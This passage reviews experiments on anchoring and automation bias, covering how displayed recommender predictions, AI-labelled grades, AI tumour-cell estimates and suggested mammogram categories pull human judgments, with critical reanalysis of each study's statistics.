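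The high and low predictions were three points apart in every row. In a later review, *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2022) give the effect size as 0.35 and call it robust across films, shows, songs and jokes. The direction has been consistent, but the effect was smaller in both television experiments, possibly because the viewers gave a single rating after at least twenty minutes of watching, whereas the joke readers rated forty short items in a row, each with a number next to it. A reviewer working through a queue of graded answers is doing a task more like the joke readers'.

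### How a shifted rating returns to the system

A recommender system learns from the ratings people submit, so an anchored rating affects its later predictions. For example, if the system predicts 4 stars for a film that a user would rate 2 on her own, a w of 0.35 moves her rating 0.7 stars toward the prediction, and she submits 2.7.

The company running the system then compares the prediction with the rating. The true error was 2 points, but the recorded error is 1.3, so the system looks more accurate than it is. In general, the recorded error is (1 − w) times the true error.

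The system then trains on the 2.7 as if it were her real opinion, so it corrects itself too little. If it moves its prediction a tenth of the way toward each new rating, and every viewer would independently give the film 2 stars, it needs seven independent ratings to halve its error, but eleven anchored ones. The error eventually disappears in this simple case, but more slowly, because each new viewer sees a prediction that is still too high and submits a rating pulled toward it. Cosley and colleagues had drawn a similar conclusion from their MovieLens experiments, that systems would take longer than expected to recover from false ratings.

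The joke experiment allows a rough check on how much more accurate the system looks when raters see its predictions. If everyone moved 35% of the way from their own rating to the prediction, the standard deviation of rating drift should be 35% smaller beside an unaltered prediction than with no prediction. It was only about 9% smaller, at 0.97 compared with 1.07. The second television experiment showed no reduction.

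The comparison is imperfect because only about half of the joke readers rated jokes without a prediction in that part of the experiment, and those jokes always came last. Still, the gap between 9% and 35% is large. Perhaps some people respond to a high prediction by adding a little to the rating they had in mind, even if that rating was already higher than the prediction. Raising the prediction would then raise their ratings, as the slope shows, without bringing them closer to the prediction. In that case, 0.35 is still a good measure of how strongly the displayed number affects ratings, but it overstates how much the loop hides the system's errors.

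Zhou, Zhang and Adomavicius (2022) simulated the feedback loop between predicted ratings and user ratings over many rounds in *Longitudinal Impact of Preference Biases on Recommender Systems' Performance*. Anchored ratings made the system's predictions less accurate over time, and the simulated users ended up with less varied items that suited them less well. Larger biases did disproportionately more damage. The effects were worst for unpopular items and items whose content differed little from that of others.

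In the simulation, deliberately altering the predictions for a few items, even briefly, also had long-lasting effects on what users consumed. A real system's predictions also influence what people watch, which may be why its errors last longer than those in the film example. If a prediction is far too low, few people will watch the film and submit the ratings that would correct it.

### Changing the display and correcting the data

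*Reducing Recommender System Biases* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2019) tested seven ways of displaying predicted joke ratings to see if any made the predictions less influential. The researchers had raised or lowered the predictions by one point, and participants' ratings were clearly biased with all seven displays. When the prediction was shown as a precise number, ratings were 0.80 points higher after a raised prediction than after a lowered one. Those predictions were two points apart, so the pull was 0.40 per point. The pull per point was about 0.25 with a precise graphical display and 0.22 with a binary display, which can take only two values. After the researchers accounted for differences between participants, only the binary display and a vague graphical display had a significantly weaker pull than the precise number.

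A second experiment in the same study also varied how people entered their own ratings. The pull was 0.35 to 0.39 per point when the prediction and the response had the same format, both graphical or both numerical, and roughly a third lower, at 0.25 to 0.28, when the formats differed. As with the Toronto lakes, a value had more influence when people could use it in their own answer without converting it.

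Hiding the predicted ratings worked better. In an experiment that Adomavicius and colleagues describe in their review, people saw lists of items recommended to them by a system. Lists with predicted ratings biased people's own ratings as usual, but lists without them had no detectable effect. It seems that people can know a system recommends an item without being anchored, as long as they don't see the predicted rating.

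The alternative is to leave the display alone and correct the ratings afterwards. If everyone had the same known w, this would be simple:

independent rating = (submitted rating − w × prediction) / (1 − w).

For the film with a predicted rating of 4 and a submitted rating of 2.7, the formula recovers the true rating of 2. But if another user ignores predictions and thinks the film deserves 2.7, the formula wrongly changes her rating to 2 as well. People do seem to differ in how much predictions influence them. In the joke experiment, the correlation between the shift and the drift ranged from −0.27 for one reader to 0.87 for another, although some of that range must be noise, since each reader rated only 40 jokes with predictions.

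The correction also requires the prediction each person saw, which a table of past ratings does not contain. Zhou and colleagues found that past ratings alone are probably not enough to remove the bias, and proposed two methods that use other information a platform could collect. A platform could estimate w directly by sometimes hiding its predictions or shifting them at random, as the experimenters did, but users might object to the shifts if they found out.

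### Movement without a right answer

These experiments show that ratings moved, but not that they became less accurate, because taste has no correct answer. If a viewer would have given a comedy 3 stars but gives it 3.5 after seeing a prediction of 4.5, nobody can prove that 3 was right. She may even have learned something from the prediction, since a real one is based on how she has rated similar shows. Adomavicius and colleagues call the shift "preference pollution" because designers of these systems want the rating to reflect only the viewer's experience of the item. By that standard, any shift is a fault, even if the viewer had good reason to change her rating.

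Careless answering does not seem to explain the shift in ratings. In another experiment covered by the review, people listened to samples of songs and could buy them at a price they named, from 0 to 99 cents. Raising the predicted rating by one star raised the price people were willing to pay by almost 20%. The dice in the Amsterdam wine experiment had no detectable effect on prices, which fits the view that people follow numbers they take to be informative. The average rating from other users influenced joke ratings about as much as a personalised prediction did, and showing both numbers together had no more effect than showing one.

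Oezcelik and Tolksdorf (2023), in *Non-numerical and social anchoring in consumer-generated ratings*, designed a rating task that does have a best answer and found much weaker anchoring. Their 246 participants moved a slider to rate a product's quality, which was equally likely to be anywhere within an interval marked on the screen. The best answer was the middle of the interval, and in the round that counted for payment, each pixel of error cost one cent. Compared with no suggestion, a suggested rating at the top of the slider raised ratings by only about 3% of the interval's width, and one at the bottom did not lower them. When the suggestion was the average rating that the participant's group gave in the previous round, the pull was about 0.08, and it came mainly from averages that were too high.

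These participants could see roughly where the best answer was and that the extreme suggestions were outside the interval. Two thirds of those who saw the high suggestion gave it the lowest possible score for trustworthiness. Participants trusted the group average more, although it was just as uninformative because each round had a new interval.

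## Teachers correcting a wrong grade

Unlike a film rating, a school grade can have a right answer if the marking scheme settles what the work deserves. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested whether teachers would correct a plainly wrong grade, and whether believing an AI had given it made a difference.

The experiment involved 1,339 working teachers in Greece with an average of about twenty years' experience. Each teacher saw one piece of student work in her own subject, a list that marked each of five parts of the answer as correct or incorrect, and a grade of 5 out of 10. The experimenters told some teachers that a colleague had given the 5 and others that an algorithmic grading system had. Each teacher then entered the grade she thought the work deserved, from 0 to 10.

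The displayed grade of 5 was always wrong by three points. Some teachers saw work with four correct parts and one incorrect part, for which the fair grade was 8, and others saw work with one correct part and four incorrect parts, for which it was 2. Each teacher was randomly assigned the work and the label they saw. Anyone could find the error by counting the correct parts. A teacher who counts has an error variance close to zero, so the optimal weight for her to put on the displayed score is also close to zero.

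Goulas and colleagues measured the absolute distance between each teacher's grade and the fair grade. A teacher who left the grade of 5 unchanged would be three points away.

| Displayed grade of 5 | Fair grade | Label | Average distance from fair grade | Share of the 3-point error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | Colleague | 1.38 | 46% |
| Too harsh | 8 | AI | 1.58 | 53% |
| Too lenient | 2 | Colleague | 1.93 | 64% |
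| Too lenient | 2 | AI | 1.81 | 60% |

On average, about half to two thirds of the error remained, even though the list showed the teachers everything they needed to correct it. These averages could mean that most teachers corrected about half the error, or that about half of them gave the fair grade and the rest left the 5 unchanged. The difference matters for designing a check, because a second teacher would often catch what the first one missed if some teachers correct the grade fully, but not if everyone makes the same partial correction.

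### Why the remaining error is not a weight of advice

The 46% would be a weight of advice of 0.46 only if every teacher would have given exactly the fair grade without seeing the 5. The experiment can't show whether they would have, because every teacher saw the 5. Some may have given a different grade anyway because they give credit for effort or think one part of the answer matters more than the others. For example, a teacher who believes that any serious attempt deserves at least a 4 would grade at least two points above the fair grade of 2 without seeing the 5.

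Generosity of this kind could also explain why more of the error remained when the 5 was too lenient, since it raises grades toward an 8 but away from a 2. A short calculation can remove it. Suppose that teachers on their own would add the same bonus to the fair grade in both cases and then move a share w of the way to 5, and that all their final grades fall between 5 and the fair grade. With the colleague label, the average grades are then 8 − 1.38 = 6.62 and 2 + 1.93 = 3.93. The bonus cancels when one subtracts them:

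6.62 − 3.93 = (1 − w) × (8 − 2).

This gives a w of 0.55 and a bonus of about 0.6 points. The same calculation with the AI label gives a w of 0.57.

The calculation still can't distinguish anchoring from a habit of avoiding extreme grades, because 5 is also the middle of the scale. If teachers who saw no grade would give the better work a 7 and the worse work a 3, the same data would imply a w of only about 0.33. The experiment therefore doesn't show how strongly teachers anchor on the displayed grade, though Goulas and colleagues may well be right in concluding that the effect is strong.

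The teachers graded another exercise beforehand with no displayed score, and gave it about 6.6 on average. That average can't replace the missing independent ratings because the work was different. Showing some teachers a 3 and others a 7 beside the same work would have produced an anchoring index without a control group. Goulas and colleagues suggest varying the displayed grade in future experiments.

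### What the AI label changed

The comparison between labels avoids this problem because teachers in both groups saw the same work and the same 5. When the 5 was too harsh, teachers' grades were on average 0.20 points (about 14%) further from the fair grade with the AI label than with the colleague label.

The paper's headline figure of 22% comes from a regression that compares teachers within the same county and subject and adjusts for factors such as age, education and how generously they had graded the earlier exercise. The adjusted difference is 0.30 points, which is 22% of the colleague-label average (1.386, according to the paper's text). Adjusting only for county and subject gives 0.264 points, or 19%.

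Such adjustments are legitimate and can correct for chance differences between the groups. But the estimate grew by half when the researchers made them, which is a reason to treat 22% as approximate. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.10 to 0.50 points, or about 8% to 36%, and includes the raw difference.

The 22% refers to how far grades were from the fair grade, not how many teachers failed to correct the 5. *AI blind spot*, a Monash Business School article publicising the study, describes the result as a lower likelihood of correction. But the average distance would also grow if just as many teachers corrected the grade but changed it by less.

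The effect is also small compared with the three-point error. With the colleague label, teachers left 46% of the error uncorrected, and the adjusted effect of the AI label would raise that to 56%. Most of the uncorrected error was therefore present even when teachers believed that a person had given the grade.

When the 5 was too lenient, teachers came slightly closer to the fair grade with the AI label (adjusted difference −0.11 points). The interval runs from −0.63 to 0.41, so the result is compatible with an increase of 0.30 points, the same as for harsh errors, and with a decrease twice that size. The experiment detected no effect of the label on lenient errors, but it did not rule out an important one.

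Goulas and colleagues report that the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient errors when they analysed all the teachers together. The separate estimates make this difference look less certain. They are 0.41 points apart, and if they were independent, the interval for that difference would run from about −0.15 to 0.96. The joint analysis may be more precise because teachers from the same counties graded both kinds of work, but the finding for harsh errors is better supported than the claim that the effect differs for lenient ones.

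The experiment's public plan doesn't include that contrast. *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations* (Goulas and Megalokonomou, 2024) registered a study of 600 participants in two groups, one for each label. The main question was how close teachers' grades would be to the first grader's. Measuring the distance from the fair grade instead makes little difference, since the two distances add up to three for any grade between the first grader's 5 and the fair grade.

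Separating harsh from lenient errors matters more, because it gives two chances to find a significant effect. A simple correction is to double the p-value. The fully adjusted result stays well below the usual 0.05 threshold (0.003 becomes 0.006), but the one adjusted only for county and subject is just below it (0.022 becomes 0.044).

### Which teachers deferred to the AI?

For harsh errors, the AI label added 0.46 points to the distance among teachers younger than 51, 0.44 among those with a master's degree or doctorate, 0.53 among humanities teachers and 0.49 among those who rated their technological literacy highly. The effect was small and not statistically significant among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, science and mathematics teachers, and those less confident with technology.

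Monash Business School presents this as evidence that the people who might be expected to use AI most critically are the least likely to challenge it. But Goulas and colleagues warn that some of the confidence intervals overlap, including those for younger and older teachers, so the groups may not differ. They also compared teachers by gender, experience, study abroad, school location and grading leniency, and with so many comparisons, a few apparent differences are likely to arise by chance.

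To explain the humanities teachers' results, Goulas and colleagues suggest that people follow an algorithm more when the criteria are ambiguous. That would fit the earlier finding that judges consider a wide range of sentences acceptable. But the humanities teachers in this experiment had a list of correct and incorrect parts, as the other teachers did, so they had little ambiguity to resolve. Perhaps they brought a habit from their ordinary marking, where a checklist rarely determines the grade.

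### Did a harsh AI seem more competent?

After entering a grade, teachers rated the grader's ability, intentions, fairness and responsibility, and how well they understood its reasoning, on scales from −5 to +5. Goulas and colleagues then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the label's effect passed through each perception. For harsh errors, the total effect was 0.30 points, of which they attribute 0.218 (about 73%) to perceived ability and 0.143 (about 47%) to perceived responsibility. The shares add up to more than 100% because each analysis considered one perception at a time, and teachers who rated the grader highly in one respect tended to do so in the others.

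The proposed explanation is that people defer to a strict AI because they take strictness as a sign of competence. But the paper reports that teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's for both kinds of error, though by less when the grade was harsh. This is hard to reconcile with the mediation result.

The part of the effect that passes through ability is the product of how much the AI label changes the grader's rated ability and how much the distance from the fair grade changes with each extra point of rated ability. If the label lowers rated ability, the product can be positive only if the second number is also negative. For example, if the label lowers rated ability by one point and each extra point goes with a distance 0.218 points smaller, the product is 0.218, as reported. But that would mean teachers who rated the grader as more able corrected it more, which is the opposite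 of deferring to competence. Deference could still explain the effect if the statistical adjustments made the label's effect on rated ability positive, but random assignment makes that unlikely.

Megalokonomou has given two different accounts outside the paper. She told Monash Business School that people read an AI's strictness as competence. But in an interview with Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, she said that teachers had rated the AI as less competent than a colleague and that distrust had not made them more vigilant. The second account fits the ratings better but does not explain why teachers deferred to the AI.

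Another difficulty is that Goulas and colleagues asked about perceptions after the grade, so grading could have influenced the perceptions. They chose this order to keep the questions from influencing the grade. A teacher who had just left a 5 unchanged might rate the grader as more able than one who had just corrected it to an 8. The researchers call the mediation results suggestive and propose experiments that vary what teachers know about a grader's accuracy. The evidence that the label affects harsh errors does not depend on the mediation results, because the experimenters assigned the label at random.

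### Strict and lenient errors in real marking

Goulas and colleagues acknowledge that their task was easier than ordinary grading. They chose it to isolate teachers' reluctance to overrule a source. They note that ambiguity, fatigue and time pressure could make teachers either rely more on the AI or think more independently. They tested one displayed grade and one size of error, in one country, and their teachers were older and more highly educated than Greek teachers in general. The median participant finished the whole survey in about seven minutes, and no real student's grade was at stake.

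*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) reports a classroom trial in which eleven teaching assistants marked essays for an economics course at the University of Michigan. Each assistant marked one assignment without AI and another with access to judgments from OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on whether the essay met each item in a detailed rubric. The assistants reversed 11.3% of the model's judgments and kept the rest.

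These figures alone don't show whether the assistants reversed enough judgments. An expert who reviewed 60 essays agreed with a GPT-4o scorer of the same kind on 84.6% of the items, which would mean about 15% of its judgments were wrong. At that rate, roughly a quarter of the mistakes would have remained even if every reversal corrected a real one. But this estimate assumes that the expert was always right and that the 60 essays were typical of those the assistants saw. The newer models GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro agreed with the expert only about one percentage point more often, so some of the disagreement may come from unclear rubric items.

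The assistants' scores were also more consistent with one another when they could see the AI's judgments. Lu and colleagues count this as a benefit, which it would be if the AI helped the assistants apply the rubric correctly. But scores would also become more consistent if the AI's judgments pulled all the assistants in the same direction, and mistakes that all reviewers share are harder to find by comparing their scores. An automated analysis rated the assistants' written comments as slightly more accurate with the AI than without it (97.6% compared with 96.0%).

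The assistants noticed that the AI tended to be too strict, and several preferred this. If the AI marks a required point as missing, the assistant can look for it and may find it, but if the AI wrongly marks the point as present, she has little reason to look again. This suggests that lenient errors are more dangerous, whereas in the Greek experiment the AI label detectably worsened the correction of harsh errors only. The two findings are compatible because the Greek teachers had a list of every mistake, so they could see the mistakes even when the grade was too lenient. Reviewers who have to find the mistakes themselves are in the assistants' position. However, the assistants' view is based on their impression of how they worked, not on a count of the errors they missed.

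A number from a machine can also change a teacher's grade even when that number is not a suggested grade. Du, Liu and Xian (2026), in *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing*, asked 214 university teachers to mark the same Chinese course paper out of 100. Each teacher first saw a fictitious software report estimating how much of the text an AI had written. The average mark was 73.3 when the reported estimate was 7% and 60.6 when it was 87%. When the report also highlighted four sentences in red, the averages were 71.9 and 51.6.

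The marks moved away from the number, so this is not anchoring. If teachers had simply adjusted their marks toward a large number on a 0 to 100 scale, the 87 should have raised them. The teachers evidently responded to what the number meant, and any pull toward the number itself was too weak to offset that response.

Some of the reduction may have been reasonable, since a teacher might give less credit for work she thinks the student didn't write. But without highlighting, average ratings of the paper's logical structure also fell, from 4.5 to 3.5 out of 7, even though a paper's structure doesn't depend on who wrote it. Du and colleagues had no group without a report, so they could not separate the penalty for an 87% from any reassurance from a 7%.

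### Trials with a group that sees no AI grade

Two registered trials could provide the comparison that the Greek experiment lacks. In the first, *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025) planned to have about 1,500 teachers grade several short pieces of student work. For each piece, a teacher sees no AI grade, an AI grade alone, or an AI grade with some context and a one-sentence reason. The average of the grades given without an AI grade would serve as the independent rating, so the researchers could estimate w directly.

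Because the AI grade is accurate for some pieces and inaccurate for others, the trial could also show whether teachers give more weight to accurate grades than to inaccurate ones, and whether a short reason helps them tell the difference.

The other trial, *Teacher Biases and AI* (2026), registered by Goulas, Megalokonomou and Hedier Tajali, is for 3,000 teachers, each marking one real handwritten script. A third work without AI, a third can use an ordinary chatbot, and a third can use an assistant set up to give either fair or harsh guidance. Comparing the harsh assistant with no AI would show how far strict advice lowers grades, but the plan includes no lenient assistant, so the trial can't show whether teachers resist lenient errors better than harsh ones. The researchers planned to finish the two trials in January and July 2026 respectively, but there appear to be no published results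 from either yet.

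## Pathologists estimating tumour cells with an AI estimate on screen

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue without AI assistance. Two weeks later, the same people estimated it again for the same images, this time with an AI system's estimate on the screen. The Greek study had no such comparison, because the teachers never graded the same work without seeing the 5. All but three of the pathology professionals were fully trained pathologists, and 15 had more than 15 years of experience.

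Pathologists routinely estimate what percentage of the cells in a sample come from the tumour, because a genetic test can give a false negative if too few do. Counting every cell takes too long, so they judge by eye. This is difficult, partly because the percentage is based on the number of cells, not the area they cover, and cells vary a lot in size. Pathologists' estimates for the same sample often differ widely. To get the correct percentages, the researchers used public data sets in which individual cells were already labelled.

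The estimates came from a real AI system, which detected the cells in each image, classified them as tumour or non-tumour and calculated the percentage of tumour cells. It was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the same experiment, reports that the screen also showed the tumour cell and the non-tumour cell that the AI had classified with the most confidence. Participants could switch on coloured dots marking every cell the AI had detected. For half the images in each round, a ten-second countdown ran and the image blurred before the countdown ended, though participants could still answer late.

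### Reading the regression

Rosbach and colleagues used a regression to describe how the second estimate depended on the other two:

second estimate = constant + 0.55 × first estimate + 0.44 × AI estimate

The model also allows for some participants giving generally higher estimates than others. The second estimate is on average 5.5 points higher when the first estimate is 10 points higher and the AI's is unchanged, and 4.4 points higher when the AI's estimate is 10 points higher and the first is unchanged. The two coefficients (0.55 and 0.44) add up to almost 1, so the second estimate looks like a weighted average in which the AI's estimate gets slightly less than half the weight. The AI's coefficient was 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it.

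As a measure of reliance on the AI, the researchers also calculated the variant of the weight of advice that ignores the direction of movement:

reliance = |second − first| / (|second − AI| + |second − first|)

The average was 0.51, and the researchers took this and the regression as evidence of moderate anchoring.

### Fewer errors on average, but some new ones

The participants' average error fell from about 14.4 percentage points in the first round to 12.0 with the AI. To find out whether the AI also caused errors, Rosbach and colleagues used a threshold of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. They counted an estimate as right if it was on the same side of 25% as the true value.

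In 38 of the 560 AI-assisted judgments, someone who had been right in the first round switched to the AI's wrong answer. The opposite happened 29 times. Agreeing with the AI on this yes-or-no question therefore did slightly more harm than good, although the difference could easily be chance. The average error can still fall, because an estimate can get much closer to the truth without crossing the threshold. If the true value is 45%, going from 70% to 50% removes most of the error but doesn't change the yes-or-no answer.

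The researchers give the rate of automation bias as about 7%, which is the 38 cases as a share of all judgments. But in many of those judgments this kind of error was impossible, because the AI was right or the person's first estimate was already wrong. Someone designing a spot check needs to know how often a reviewer who would have been right accepts a wrong score, and that rate must be higher than 7%. However, the AI may not have caused all 38 cases, since a person whose first estimate was 24% might well cross the threshold on a second look without it.

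### How much of the movement was due to the AI?

The AI round always came second, and nobody repeated the task without the AI, so some of the improvement could come from practice. A bigger problem is that people give different estimates for the same image on different days, and this variation can look like the influence of the AI on both measures.

Suppose that a pathologist ignores the AI. Her first estimate is 40%, the AI's is 60%, and two weeks later she is equally likely to answer 30% or 50%. Her reliance is 0.25 if she answers 30% and 0.5 if she answers 50%, so it averages 0.375. The ordinary weight of advice would be −0.5 or 0.5, which averages zero.

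Reliance can be even higher without the AI influencing her. If the AI's estimate predicted her second estimate as well as her own first one did, her average reliance would be 0.5. (Swapping the first estimate and the AI's in the formula turns a reliance of 0.3 into 0.7, for example, so the values balance around 0.5.) Most pathologists probably agree with themselves more than with the AI, but the observed average of 0.51 is not by itself evidence of anchoring.

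The regression accounts for direction, but it can suggest that the AI influenced a pathologist when it didn't. If her first estimate was 40% and the true value is 60%, a fresh look will probably produce an estimate above 40%. A fairly accurate AI will also give an estimate above 40%, so she moves toward it whether or not she pays attention to it. In the extreme case where her errors on the two days are unrelated, the AI is as accurate as she is, and the images differ from one another by much more than the typical error, the regression would give her first estimate and the AI's coefficients of about 0.5 each, even if the AI had no influence on her.

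An analysis in the study's appendix helps show how much this matters. The researchers ran the regression separately for cases in which the AI was closer to the truth than the person's first estimate and cases in which it was further away. The last column of the table gives the coefficient the AI would have in the extreme case just described, if nobody had looked at its estimates.

| Cases | Number | Coefficient of first estimate | Coefficient of AI estimate | AI coefficient expected with no influence |
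|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI closer to the truth | 297 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| AI further from the truth | 234 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.18 |

The expected values come from the rule for the best weight, R/(R + G). A fresh look tracks the truth, so the regression weights each earlier estimate by how well it predicts the truth. If both sets of errors follow the same bell curve, the average squared error of the estimate further from the truth is about 4.5 times that of the closer one. The AI's coefficient is then 4.5/5.5, or 0.82, when the AI is closer and 1/5.5, or 0.18, when it is further away.

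Rosbach and colleagues conclude that participants gave bad advice less weight but could not disregard it. Their data don't show that bad advice got less weight, because the split would produce a large difference between the two groups even if nobody had seen the AI's estimates. The claim that participants could not disregard bad advice is better supported. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.30 is 0.22 to 0.37, which excludes 0.18, so the AI probably pulled people toward estimates worse than their own.

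The size of that pull depends on how consistent the participants were. The true weight in these cases was 0.30 if they would otherwise have repeated their first estimates exactly, but only about 0.15 if their errors on the two days were unrelated. It could be lower still if the AI and the pathologists tended to misjudge the same images in the same direction.

The gain in accuracy also suggests, though less directly, that a weight of 0.44 is too high. If the AI was about as accurate as the participants and its errors were unrelated to theirs, a true weight of 0.44 should have reduced the average error from 14.4 points to about 10.3. A weight of 0.2 would have reduced it to about 12, as observed. The smaller gain could also be explained by errors that the AI and the participants shared.

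It is also unclear whether the number itself caused the pull. A participant who switched on the dots might have noticed a cluster of tumour cells she had overlooked and raised her estimate for that reason. Shifting the AI's percentage at random, as the experimenters did with the predicted joke ratings, would have measured the number's influence separately from that of the dots and from the participants' own inconsistency.

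### Time pressure, experience and confidence

Average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 with the countdown running, a statistically significant difference. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that hurried people rely on the AI to save mental effort. This is plausible, but hurried people are probably also less consistent. In the first round, the average error was 15.3 points with the countdown and 13.6 without. If hurried first estimates contain more random error, they predict the second estimates less well, which lowers the first estimates' coefficient in the regression and raises the AI's. Greater inconsistency also raises measured reliance, as in the example of the pathologist who ignores the AI.

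The rise in the AI's coefficient from 0.41 to 0.48 could also be due to chance. If its standard errors were similar to those in the appendix, the margin of error on the difference would be about 0.1. Time limits did not strengthen anchoring in the four experiments by Röseler and colleagues, so the evidence that haste increases anchoring is still weak.

Time pressure did not change how often people went from right to wrong, which happened 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it. The average error in those cases was larger with the countdown (27.8 points compared with 19.4), and the researchers conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe. But errors varied so much within each group that a gap this large between two groups of 19 could easily be due to chance.

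More experienced participants relied on the AI less. Reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up a four-level scale of experience, or by 0.18 between participants with less than five years and those with more than 15, though only two participants were in the lowest group. Experienced pathologists may trust their own judgment more, or their estimates may just be more consistent from day to day, which would lower their measured reliance even if the AI influenced everyone equally. If they did resist the AI more, they would also have resisted it when it was right.

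After each estimate, participants rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Reliance was 0.03 lower for each extra point of confidence in the first estimate (a borderline result) and 0.08 higher for each extra point in the AI-assisted estimate. The researchers suggest that feeling reassured by the AI may lead people to follow it more. But participants rated their confidence after answering, so it is just as likely that ending up close to the AI's estimate made them confident.

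### How this compares with other advice

Rosbach and colleagues compare their result with a typical weight of advice of about 0.3. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 346 results from 17,296 participants and found a higher average of 0.39. The average was 0.32 when the adviser's description suggested low-quality advice, 0.37 when it was neutral and 0.48 when it suggested high-quality advice. These averages may be somewhat too high, because researchers usually count a move away from the advice as zero and the studies show signs of publication bias.

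People often give more weight to advice when they think it comes from an algorithm. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) had 202 people guess a man's weight from a photograph and then showed them all the same, nearly perfect estimate. The average weight of advice was 0.45 among those who read that an algorithm had produced the estimate and 0.30 among those who read that it came from other people. The 0.45 comes from this one task, though it is often quoted as the typical weight for algorithms. In similar experiments, the weights were 0.37 for an algorithm and 0.21 for people when the task was to estimate songs' chart positions, and 0.38 and 0.26 when it was to estimate romantic attraction.

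Experts differ in how much weight they give an algorithm's advice. The 70 national security professionals who made forecasts for Logg and colleagues gave little weight to advice, whether it came from an algorithm or other people. With an algorithm's advice, they were less accurate than members of the public who received the same advice. Clinicians in *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death in advanced cancer*, however, gave an algorithm's advice a weight of 0.44 and another clinician's 0.31.

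The average weight of 0.54 for general practitioners comes from *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* (Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou, 2022), in which 157 doctors estimated the risk of bowel cancer for 20 hypothetical patients. After each estimate, they saw the result of a validated risk calculator and a reminder of their own answer, and then entered a final estimate. They had little reason to change their answer except the calculator, and they moved away from its result in only 9 of 3,140 responses. This makes their 0.54 a much cleaner measure of influence than the pathologists' 0.44, although having just committed to an answer may have made some of them reluctant to change it. Half the doctors also read how the calculator worked and how accurate it was, but this made no detectable difference to how far they moved.

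In their earlier paper on the pathologists, Rosbach and colleagues argued that people give more weight to an AI that confirms their own mistakes. Among mistaken judgments, the AI's coefficient was 0.60 when its estimate was within 15 points of the pathologist's first estimate and 0.43 when it was further away. But the two groups are not comparable, because the researchers limited the closer group, and not the other, to cases in which the first estimate, the AI's estimate and the final estimate were all wrong in the same direction. The general practitioners moved further when the calculator's result was further from their own estimate, and the share of the distance they covered fell only slightly.

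The doctors' average weight was 0.54, but only 12% of responses had a weight between 0.4 and 0.6. The doctors kept their own estimate in 29% of responses and adopted the calculator's in 27%. If reviewers in a spot check behaved the same way, an average weight of about a half would mean that many of their ratings were copies of the grader's score. Copying hides a reviewer's disagreement with the grader, while a rating moved only halfway still shows the disagreement and its direction.

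## Radiologists shown an AI category or probability

Two experiments with radiologists produced results that seem to contradict each other but can both be right. In one, a wrong category on the screen cut inexperienced readers' accuracy from about 80% to 20%, which looks like very strong anchoring. In the other, radiologists who saw an AI system's probabilities gave them too little weight. The inexperienced readers in the first experiment may even have followed the AI too little.

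### A wrong category beside a mammogram

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale (Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System), which describes how suspicious a breast image looks. Category 1 means nothing to report, 2 a benign finding, 3 a probably benign one, 4 a suspicious one and 5 one that is very likely to be cancer. A woman normally returns to routine screening after a 1 or 2, has an early follow-up after a 3 and has a biopsy after a 4 or 5, so a one-point difference between 3 and 4 can determine whether she has a biopsy.

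Next to each mammogram, the radiologists saw a category presented as an AI system's, but the researchers had chosen it. The interface also overlaid the image with a heatmap that they could turn off, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. The suggested category was right for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

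The first three columns of figures below come from the study and from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*. The last two columns are estimates, explained after the table.

| Readers | Average experience with mammograms | Correct with right suggestion | Correct with wrong suggestion | Estimated share who copied | Estimated accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
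| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% | 60% | 49% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% | 57% | 57% |
| 5 very experienced | almost 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% | 37% | 72% |

The 60-point fall among inexperienced readers is not the damage done by wrong suggestions, because the right suggestions presumably helped them reach 79.7%. The researchers acknowledged that they had no comparison with readers working without AI. A simple model can stand in for one. Suppose that readers copy the suggestion in a share f of cases, whatever they see in the image, and ignore it in the rest, where they are right with probability a. Then

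accuracy with a right suggestion = f + (1 − f) × a

accuracy with a wrong suggestion = (1 − f) × a

and subtracting the second line from the first leaves f. For the inexperienced readers f is 0.60, and a is 0.198/0.40, or about 0.49. By this estimate, wrong suggestions cost them about 30 points of accuracy and right suggestions gained them about 30.

The model assumes that the mammograms with wrong suggestions were no harder than the others. If they were harder, their difficulty explains part of the gap, and the true share of copying is lower. The model also treats every error as copying, but a reader who would have chosen 2 and was shown a 5 might have settled on 4. When categories are scored only as right or wrong, this partial shift can't be distinguished from copying the 5.

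The system's first ten suggestions were all correct. Someone who starts out thinking every accuracy from 0 to 100% is equally likely should expect a system to be right 11 times out of 12 after seeing ten successes in a row. After that, the system was right only 70% of the time. Readers who could tell that the early suggestions were correct therefore had good reason to trust the system more than its later suggestions deserved. The inexperienced readers' median ratings were 9 out of 10 for the AI's accuracy and 2 for their own skill.

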